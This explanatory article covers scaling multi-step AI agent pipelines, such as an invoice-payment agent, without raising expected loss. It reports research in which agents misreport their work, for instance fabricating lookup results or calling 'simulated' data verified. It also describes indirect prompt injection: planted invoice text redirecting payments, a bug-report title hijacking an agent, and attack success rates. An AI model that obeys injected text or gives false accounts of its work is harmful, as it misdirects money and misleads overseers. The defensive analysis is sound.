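# Scaling multi-step AI agent pipelines while holding risk constant

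## What is an agentic pipeline, and what does holding its risk constant mean?

An agentic pipeline is a chain of steps in which a language model reads information, makes decisions and acts through software tools. Companies use such pipelines to answer customers, sort out software faults, prepare insurance approvals and process bills. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agentic pipeline changes records, sends messages or moves money, so a mistake can do harm before anyone sees it.

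When a pipeline works, its owners tend to want it to handle more tasks a day, run longer chains of steps, use more tools, and pause less often for human input. Each of these changes adds opportunities for harm. Scaling a pipeline while holding risk constant means getting the extra output without raising the expected harm, so the owners first have to decide how to count that harm. The example here is an invented company that pays its suppliers' invoices, and all of its figures are illustrative.

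### One invoice, ten steps

Suppose a supplier emails a company an invoice for office paper. The company's pipeline is built around a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and takes text as input. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that a standard language model can only generate text, so on its own it could write about the invoice but not pay it. To pay it, the model needs tools, which are pieces of software it can call. This pipeline has four: a search of company records, a lookup of ledger codes, a form for writing entries and a payment order to the bank.

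The harness is the ordinary software that connects the model to the tools. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces rules. For the paper invoice, the harness first sends the model the company's instructions, the text of the invoice and a description of each tool. The model returns a structured request to search the records for the supplier's name. The harness checks whether its rules allow that search, runs it and adds the result to the running record, which goes into the model's next input. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the same cycle across a range of current systems. A step is one turn of this cycle, made up of one model decision, the action it triggers and the result.

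The model then takes nine more steps. It looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts, finds the delivery note, searches for an earlier payment of the same invoice, checks the bank details against the supplier's record and finds the right ledger code. It then enters the invoice, orders the payment and files a confirmation. Seven of the ten steps only read or compare information. The other three write something, and of those only the payment order moves money.

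Liu separates the harness from two things that people often confuse with it, the environment and the platform. The environment is the world the agent acts on, here the ledger, the mailbox and the bank. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent, such as a vendor's cloud service. A company that buys its model from a vendor can seldom retrain it, and it cannot rewrite the bank's systems, but it can usually decide what its harness permits. In Liu's examples, a harness with no cap on the number of rounds allows endless loops, and one without permission checks allows destructive actions.

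An agent's error rate depends on both its model and its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a test of "an agent" is a test of the two working together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory. The effect can be large. In an older result that Liu cites, GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test once developers ran it in a loop that let it revise its work. A company that rebuilds its harness therefore has to measure the agent's error rate again.

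The invoice company should also count wrong payments from its bank records, whatever the model wrote at the end of the run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may report a booking when the database holds no reservation.

### Fixed workflows and agents

The ten steps could form a fixed workflow, a pipeline in which programmers write the order of steps in code and the model works inside individual steps. The purchase order step then always comes second, however the model interpreted the supplier's name. Alternatively, an agent could do the work. An agent is a model running in a loop that chooses its own next step. Given the same invoice, the same tools and an instruction to pay what the company owes, it might finish in eight steps. If the order number is missing, it might search old correspondence, try a similar supplier name,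 compare three candidate orders and finish in thirty steps.

This distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's December 2024 post *Building effective agents*, which recommends the simplest design that does the job. Workflows handle well-defined tasks predictably, while agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. The post also warns that agents cost more to run and that their errors can compound from one step to the next.

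According to Liu, many production systems combine fixed workflows with agents by fixing the order of the main steps and giving the model some freedom within them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which handles insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks, and the model works on its own within each step. "Agentic pipeline" covers fixed workflows, agents and mixtures of this kind.

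### How far firms have gone

Most of the 2026 adoption figures come from firms that sell related services and so have an interest in showing a growing market that needs help. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year before. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Use within firms is still limited, since no more than 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any single function.

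In *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) asked 505 decision makers at very large companies what their most advanced agent could do. The research firm HFS carried out the study with Infosys, an IT services company. In response, 29% said it could do a single task, such as sending a reminder. Another 31% chose "multi-step logic", for which the questionnaire gave the example of processing an invoice and routing it for approval. HFS classes both as simple, rules-based work. The invoice pipeline described above also makes the payment, so it goes a little further than the agents at these 60% of companies. Only 16% reported an agent that operates across the whole enterprise, and 12% were comfortable with agents using sensitive data. In another survey, with the outsourcing company Genpact, HFS Research (2026) found that nearly 80% still ran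 their agents in supervised or assisted modes.

The McKinsey and HFS percentages are not directly comparable because McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps on their own, whereas HFS also counted agents that do only one thing.

As a check from researchers with less commercial interest, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and analysed survey answers on 86 deployed systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Teams deliberately gave up capability to keep control, because reliability was their biggest problem. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as fixed rates. The data also stop in November 2025, and models have improved a good deal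 since. Even so, Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) described firms in September 2026 that were still restricting what agents may do and which systems they may reach, though part of its evidence is the same HFS survey.

### Counting the risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for AI, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Engineers commonly combine the two by multiplying them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, gives the expected loss from an event as its probability times its damage, in euros per year. A payment pipeline runs every day, so dollars per day are handier, and the probability becomes a frequency:

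expected loss per day = runs per day × steps per run × harmful actions per step × share not caught × average loss

A run is one task from start to finish, here one invoice. A harmful action is one that causes a loss if nothing stops it, such as a payment to the wrong account. Many errors are not harmful in this sense. If the model misspells a supplier's name and the search finds nothing, it can search again, and the company loses only a few seconds. The share not caught, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions that the company's checks let through. The average loss covers only these uncaught actions. It will be higher than the average for all harmful actions if the checks stop small mistakes more reliably than large ones.

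The invented company starts by processing 1,000 invoices a day at 10 steps each, or 10,000 steps a day. One step in 100,000 produces a harmful action, which goes uncaught and costs $5,000. That makes one harmful action every ten days and an expected loss of $500 a day. The company then takes on ten times as many invoices and lets the pipeline handle awkward cases as well, so each invoice now needs 20 steps.

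| Illustration | At the start | After growth | After growth, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices per day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Steps per invoice | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Steps per day | 10,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions per day | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Share not caught | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| Expected loss per day | $500 | $10,000 | $500 |
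| Expected loss per invoice | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.05 |

Output rose tenfold, but the number of steps rose twentyfold, and so did the expected loss. To get back to $500, the company needs to cut that loss by a factor of 20. Checks that catch 80% of harmful actions cut it by a factor of five, and limits that reduce the average loss to a quarter cut it by another factor of four. With only one of these measures, the checks would need to catch 95% of harmful actions, or the limits would need to reduce the average loss to $250. The remaining $500 is the unmanaged risk, which is the expected harm left after checks, access limits and recovery.

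The calculation assumes that the rate of harmful actions per step stays the same as the pipeline grows. This is optimistic, because the extra steps come from the awkward invoices, where mistakes are presumably more likely. If the rate doubled to two per 100,000 steps, the controlled pipeline would lose $1,000 a day.

### Constant in which sense?

People who promise to hold risk constant may mean different things, and for the invoice company the difference amounts to thousands of dollars a day.

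Constant risk per task means each invoice has the same expected loss as before, 50 cents. At 10,000 invoices a day, this allows an expected loss of $5,000 a day. The uncontrolled pipeline exceeds even this limit because every invoice now passes through twice as many steps. A supplier waiting for one payment has reason to care about this measure, and a company that earns ten times as much from ten times the work may accept ten times the loss.

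Another aim is for total risk to grow more slowly than output. Output has grown tenfold, so total risk, which started at $500 a day, must stay below $5,000. The 80% checks alone achieve this, with risk at $2,000 a day. The aim is rather weak, since an increase to $4,900 a day would also meet it.

Constant total risk, the strict sense of the phrase, means $500 a day however many invoices go through, which at the new volume is five cents each. The reason to want this is that the company's cash reserve, its insurance cover and the team that chases misdirected payments may not grow with the pipeline. People outside the company who suffer from its mistakes also get no share of the extra output. A company that writes down such a figure as a limit has a risk budget, though proving that it has stayed within the budget is a separate and harder job.

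Expected loss per step is a poor measure for any of these purposes. It stayed at five cents through the growth, while the daily loss rose from $500 to $10,000. A team that reports only its error rate per step would have missed that increase.

### What a constant average can hide

Very different patterns of loss can have the same expected loss, because expected loss is an average. With controls in place, the invented company has 0.4 uncaught harmful actions a day at an average of $1,250. Suppose it reached those figures by capping the size of each payment, so that 999 of every 1,000 uncaught actions cost only $250. But the agent can still edit suppliers' bank details, and one uncaught action in 1,000 diverts a series of payments meant for a large supplier and costs about $1 million. The average is still $1,250 and the expected loss is still $500 a day.

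At that rate, the million-dollar loss happens about once every seven years, a chance of roughly 14% in any given year. In years without it, the company loses about $100 a day and may conclude that its larger pipeline is safer than the small one was. If harmful actions occur independently of each other, the standard deviation of the daily loss, a measure of how much it varies around its average, has risen from about $1,600 to about $20,000.

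The same thing can happen through many smaller mistakes at once. All 10,000 invoices pass through the same model and instructions, so one bad change to the instructions could misdirect 400 payments in a day. If that happened once in 1,000 days and nothing else went wrong, the average would again be 0.4 harmful actions and $500 a day, but the company would lose $500,000 in one day.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes describing risk as a "set of triplets" instead of one number. Each triplet holds a scenario, its probability and its consequence. A company can still calculate its expected loss from this list, along with other measures such as the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year. The invoice company would have to list the edited bank details as a separate scenario and estimate the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage it could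 do with the access it has. The company's risk limit then needs at least two figures: an expected loss per day, and the largest loss it will accept from a single event or on a single day.

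## How does failure grow with the number of steps?

Every extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Per-step reliability is the probability that the pipeline carries out a single step correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice pipeline has a per-step reliability of 0.99, so it picks the right record or ledger code 99 times in 100. The chance of getting two steps in a row right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For a run of n steps with per-step reliability p, the chance of getting them all right is

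success = pⁿ

All ten steps of an ordinary invoice then succeed 90% of the time, and all 20 steps of an awkward one succeed 82% of the time. A 100-step run succeeds only 37% of the time, but that would rise to 90% if the company raised its per-step reliability to 0.999.

The formula also gives the longest run that still succeeds with a chosen probability s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, and therefore

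longest run = ln s / ln p

| Per-step reliability (illustration) | Longest run at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows runs about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues derive the same relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend what a model can finish. A stricter success target shortens the run just as sharply. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a pipeline can run 692 steps if failing half the time is acceptable, but only ten if 99% of runs must succeed.

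### Two assumptions

The formula makes two assumptions that don't hold exactly in a real pipeline. The first is that errors are independent, so a mistake at step three does not change the chance of one at step four. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the run.

Long runs succeed more often than pⁿ if the model corrects some of its own errors, for example by repeating a search that found nothing. Repairing half of its errors would raise a model's success rate on a 100-step run, at 0.99 per step, from 37% to about 61%. But something outside the model has to reveal the error, as the empty search does. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without such outside evidence.

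More runs also succeed when errors cluster in a few of them. Suppose one supplier account in ten is confusing, and the model gets 90% of steps right on those accounts and every step right on the others. Average per-step reliability is still 0.99, yet about 90% of 100-step runs would succeed. Each failed run would contain many errors.

A third possibility is that reliability falls as the run goes on. In that case, a company that measures p on short runs will overestimate how reliable long runs are.

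### Testing the formula

Sinha and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A constant per-step reliability would have to be as low as 0.955 to produce that result, so the model's accuracy must have declined after the first turn.

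To find out why, the researchers edited the models' record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attributed to the longer input. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. Larger models handled long inputs better but still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes. The exception was "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The ones tested were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

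A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. However, adding listed numbers is much simpler than judging whether an invoice matches a disputed delivery, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting earlier errors.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 more realistic tasks in software, web research and document processing. Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to five minutes for a person), 59.8% on medium tasks, 50.5% on long tasks (30 minutes to two hours) and 52.1% on very long tasks.

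Success stopped falling at the end partly because the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably indicate how many steps it needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. Between short and very long tasks, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Paying invoices is closer to document processing, so the company might see a gentler decline than a software team.

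Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than the formula predicts, and they blame errors that lead to more errors. Their data only partly support this. If medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on them, one only just. On long tasks, which Khanal and colleagues treat as four times as long as short ones, eight of the ten did better than predicted. Where models did worse, harder tasks are a more likely cause. Errors that lead to more errors would not explain the shortfall, because they cluster in fewer runs and so leave more runs free of errors at the same average error rate.

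The most pessimistic results come from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026), which analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks. A curve of the form pⁿ, which assumes the same reliability p at each of n steps, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. One task required the model to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. If its per-step reliability had stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen links, but it succeeded 13% of the time.

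Most of the models Mittal tested were old or small by the time the results came out, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also unsound. They give 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, supposedly based on a mean per-step reliability of 0.61. But at that reliability, the chance of success would be about 2% over eight steps (0.61⁸) and practically zero over a hundred.

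Mittal also found that success fell faster when the model saw only a shortened history. But in Sinha's experiment, removing the history helped models that did not think before answering. Both results are plausible, because a record of earlier steps can contain mistakes that mislead the model as well as facts it still needs. A company that trims the record to save money should test the effect on its own task.

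Newer models also fail more often as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured task length by the fewest actions required, because an agent can take 50 steps failing at a simple task. The length at which performance broke down depended on the kind of work. Robot agents could fail at three actions in sequence, while web agents handled a similar number well.

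The invoice company can use pⁿ for a first estimate, but it needs to measure success on its own invoices with the number of steps it plans to run.

### Where errors start

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026). That mistake occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In a ten-step invoice run, that would be around step two, when the model looks up the purchase order. In 42% of the runs, the mistake was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed.

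The mistakes were often visible well before the end of a run. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

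Some agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the deviation.

These percentages may not be accurate or apply to agents in general. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators on the same questions. As a partial check, they compared its starting points with the steps that people had marked as decisive in 88 of the runs, and 59% were within one step. The sample also included only failed runs, so it left out any in which an agent noticed contradicting evidence and recovered. Agents in general may therefore ignore such evidence less than 88% of the time. All six systems also used several agents, which can pass errors to one another.

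### Checking during the run

Errors tend to start early, so a pipeline that is checked only at the end can do a lot of work that builds on a mistake. Suppose the invoice company also uses its pipeline to reconcile a supplier's account, which takes 100 steps at a per-step reliability of 0.99. With a perfect check at the end and a fresh start after every failure, the pipeline would need an average of 273 steps to get one correct reconciliation. With a perfect check after every ten steps, it would repeat only the ten steps since the last check and need an average of about 111.

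Checking after every step still works better than checking only at the end when checks are imperfect. If every check misses 20% of faulty work, checking only at the end leaves 74% of accepted reconciliations correct and takes an average of 203 steps for each one. Checking after every step raises the share correct to 82% and reduces the average to about 101 steps. These figures assume that errors are independent and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt.

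With frequent checks, the company would pay for about 100 checks per reconciliation instead of about two. If each check wrongly blocked 1% of correct steps, a typical run would also have about one false alarm. Checking after every few steps, or before the most important steps, may be a better tradeoff.

A long task split into short ones still needs checks. Khanal and colleagues estimate that splitting could raise DeepSeek V3's success on very long tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its success rate on short ones. But if a task needs four short parts in sequence and each succeeds 92.9% of the time, all four succeed only about 74% of the time. To reach 92.9% for the whole task, the pipeline has to detect each failed part and repeat it successfully.

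For payments, whether a check can prevent a loss also depends on its timing. The ordinary invoice run orders the payment at step nine, so a check after step ten can only show that the money has gone. A check between steps eight and nine can compare the bank details, the amount and the purchase order with the company's records when stopping the run would still cause only a delay.

The check also has to examine that evidence directly. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the evidence the agents had ignored would have caught 74% of the failures, though they did not rerun the agents to test this. After a failed check, the pipeline has to discard the agent's mistaken belief as well as its last action. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the other runs, the fault was often in the plan, which the agent would have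 followed again.

### Will better models solve this?

There is a good case that better models will solve much of this problem. By the formula, halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. The thinking models Sinha tested also avoided one cause of decline within a run.

The best-known evidence of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. As Khanal and colleagues note, METR originally found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. A correction in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models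 by up to 20%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If a model had a constant chance of error per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was about a fourteenth, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so the model fails some short ones and completes some long ones. The invoice company can't learn from either figure how long a task the model can complete 99% of the time.

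The horizons are uncertain. METR estimated 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and it called longer measurements unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

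In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In another outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

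METR's original tasks also favoured work that a program can mark as right or wrong. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included more tasks requiring judgment, where models remain weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own internal research, which come from only one company but measure actual work. The length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

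A company that gets the full benefit of a better model will still see the same share of its runs fail if it lengthens them as fast as the model improves. A 100-step run with a per-step reliability of 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time, and so does a 1,000-step run at 0.999.

### Failing without doing harm

These success rates measure whether an agent finishes its task correctly, but risk depends on what happens when it doesn't. If the invoice pipeline can't find a purchase order and passes the invoice to a clerk, the run has failed, but the company has lost only some time.

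Failures can greatly outnumber harmful actions. After it grows, the company in the illustration processes 10,000 invoices a day, each in a 20-step run. At a per-step reliability of 0.99, about 1,800 runs would fail each day. At a rate of one harmful action per 100,000 steps, there would be only two harmful actions a day.

A pipeline with a higher success rate can cause more harm. Suppose one version pays 95% of invoices correctly and sends the other 5% to the wrong account, because its instructions require it to always finish. Another version pays 80% correctly and stops without paying the rest. At 10,000 invoices a day, the first version makes 500 wrong payments. The second makes none, but it leaves 2,000 invoices for clerks, which may be more than the company can afford.

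Published failure studies provide little evidence of how often agents do damage. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system. But 72 of the runs ended with a wrong answer, and only 23 ended with no answer. If the same agents had been able to make payments, they would probably have stopped safely in only a minority of runs.

The harness can also turn a stopped run into a wrong answer. The researchers searched the original records, without relying on Claude's annotations, and found 25 runs where a content filter cut off the coordinating model and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. An invoice harness with the same flaw might order a payment after its model crashed. It should instead cancel any pending payment and send the invoice to a clerk.

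## What does each added tool or data source expose?

The failures described so far come from the model's own mistakes, but an outsider can also cause one on purpose by writing text that the model will read. Each new data source gives outsiders another place to put such text, and each new tool gives the model another way to act on it.

### How a document can give orders

A language model takes in everything as one stream of text, including the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice. It has no reliable way to tell which text the company meant as instructions and which as information. If the invoice contains a sentence saying to pay a different account, the model may do so. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction.

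The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they can't reliably tell whose instructions they are following. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and counts it among six basic weaknesses in the design of agents.

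An attacker can inject instructions directly, by typing to the model, or indirectly, by planting text in material that the model will read later. NIST also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. Indirect injection is the greater risk for the invoice company, because its suppliers send documents and never chat with the pipeline. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that allowed an indirect injection to extract data without the user doing anything.

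### Counting the paths

An injected command does damage mainly when it reaches an acting tool, one that changes a record or sends something out. The invoice pipeline started with two sources that outsiders can write to (the invoice and the delivery note) and two acting tools (the ledger form and the payment order). That makes 2 × 2 = 4 paths from an outsider's text to an action.

Suppose the company then lets the agent read supplier emails, suppliers' websites and messages on a purchasing portal, and also lets it send email and edit supplier records. With five sources and four acting tools, the pipeline now has 20 paths. The number of sources and acting tools has slightly more than doubled, from four to nine, but the number of paths has grown fivefold. A sixth source would add four more paths, one for each acting tool.

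Someone who approves each addition separately can miss this. Reading a supplier's website seems harmless, and correcting a supplier's record is routine, but an agent that can do both might let a stranger's web page change where the company sends its money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends testing tools in combination as well as alone. AgentWiki, a reference site, describes a real attack on the coding tool Cline. An AI system that sorted public bug reports followed instructions in a report's title, which anyone could write. The attackers then stole publishing credentials and released a malicious version of the software.

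Some paths matter much more than others. OpenAI suggests asking what is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. This might be a false entry that an accountant can correct if the path ends at the ledger form, or the million-dollar diversion of payments in the earlier illustration if it ends at the supplier records.

The company can also miscount its paths by overlooking indirect ones. There is no direct path between a website and the payment order if the agent never uses both in the same run. But if the ledger form copies the invoice's description field, an outsider's text enters the company's own records, where a later run can read it.

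### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Willison's test is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can send private data to an attacker. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three, because he doesn't trust products that claim to detect attacks. He argues that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

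The invoice pipeline meets the first two conditions because it reads company records and suppliers' documents. The original version couldn't send email, but an injected command could still send private data out in the reference line that a payment usually carries, which the recipient can read. Willison points out that even loading an image from the web can carry data to an attacker.

If the company restricted the reference line to the invoice number, it would close that channel, but an injected command could still send a payment to the wrong account. Willison's test doesn't cover misdirected payments because it is about stolen data.

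Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October, builds on Willison's test and covers a wider range of actions. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not act on its own, and a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The invoice pipeline has all three, so the company has to add supervision or remove a property.

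To remove A, the company could accept invoices only from suppliers it trusts. Clerks would have to handle the rest, and a criminal who took over a trusted supplier's mailbox would still get through. To restrict C, the company could have a person confirm every payment. At 10,000 invoices a day and one minute each, this would take about 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time clerks. Meta also warns that people may confirm such requests blindly.

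Removing B doesn't protect the money, because an agent that reads invoices and orders payments can pay a criminal without seeing any private data. The agent would also lose access to the purchase orders it needs to compare with the invoices. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every pair of properties "Safe", which would be wrong for this agent. A payment tool is better treated as a sensitive system itself, so any agent that can order payments has both B and C.

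Meta allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. It might, for example, browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it reads internal data. This is hard to apply to invoices because the supplier's text is still in the model's input when the payment is made at the end. The company would have to keep that text away from the model that orders the payment, which is a kind of access limit.

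Meta says its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive access rights. Even if every supplier were honest, the invoice pipeline would produce one harmful action per 100,000 steps. An invoice can also be fraudulent without containing any command. A criminal might send a normal-looking bill for goods that nobody ordered, and a model that paid it would be following its own instructions, but acting on false information.

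### Repeated exposure

Let q be the probability that a hostile document makes the agent do what the attacker wants, and k the number of hostile documents it processes. If each document has the same chance and they are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each hostile document has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (q), the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 documents, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. The expected number of successes from k hostile documents is k × q, so 1,000 documents produce one success on average.

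Attackers partly control k, unlike the rate of honest mistakes. Suppose that 100 of the invoice company's 10,000 daily invoices are hostile. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, one will succeed every ten days on average. At $5,000 per success, the expected loss would be $500 a day, which is the company's entire limit for constant total risk, leaving no allowance for honest mistakes.

### Where the formula fails

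The formula gives every hostile document the same chance of success, but an agent can't obey a command it never reads. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) measured the effect of a command's position in the run. An agent using GPT-4o-mini attempted 20 office tasks, each designed around three tool calls. Rashidi planted a command in the first tool's result, then repeated the tasks with the command at later positions.

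| Position of the command | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Runs that obeyed it | Success in all runs | Success when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Attack success fell from 60% to 0% mostly because the agent finished its task before it reached the command. The agent may also have resisted later commands better, but the numbers are too small to tell. Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool's result would remove 67% of the successful attacks. That advice wouldn't apply to the invoice pipeline, which reads the delivery note at step four of every ordinary run.

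Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the commands, but in nine of the 20 trials with the command in the first position, it called no tool and so never saw the command. Both models are small and were old by the end of 2026. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on their successor in Anthropic's range, Claude Haiku 5.5.

The formula also fails when attackers try repeatedly. Results for four versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, are directly comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports those for the two newest versions.

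| Model | Success on one attempt | Measured success after more attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others. Once they have succeeded on the easy tasks, further attempts add little.

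It could also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, which raises q. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works, so the invoice company might see no successful attacks for a year and then dozens in a day, all with the same wording.

### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates measured in 2026 range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the kind of work and the attacker. The most demanding tests let attackers adapt. In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with government institutes and AI companies, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports successful attacks on every model.

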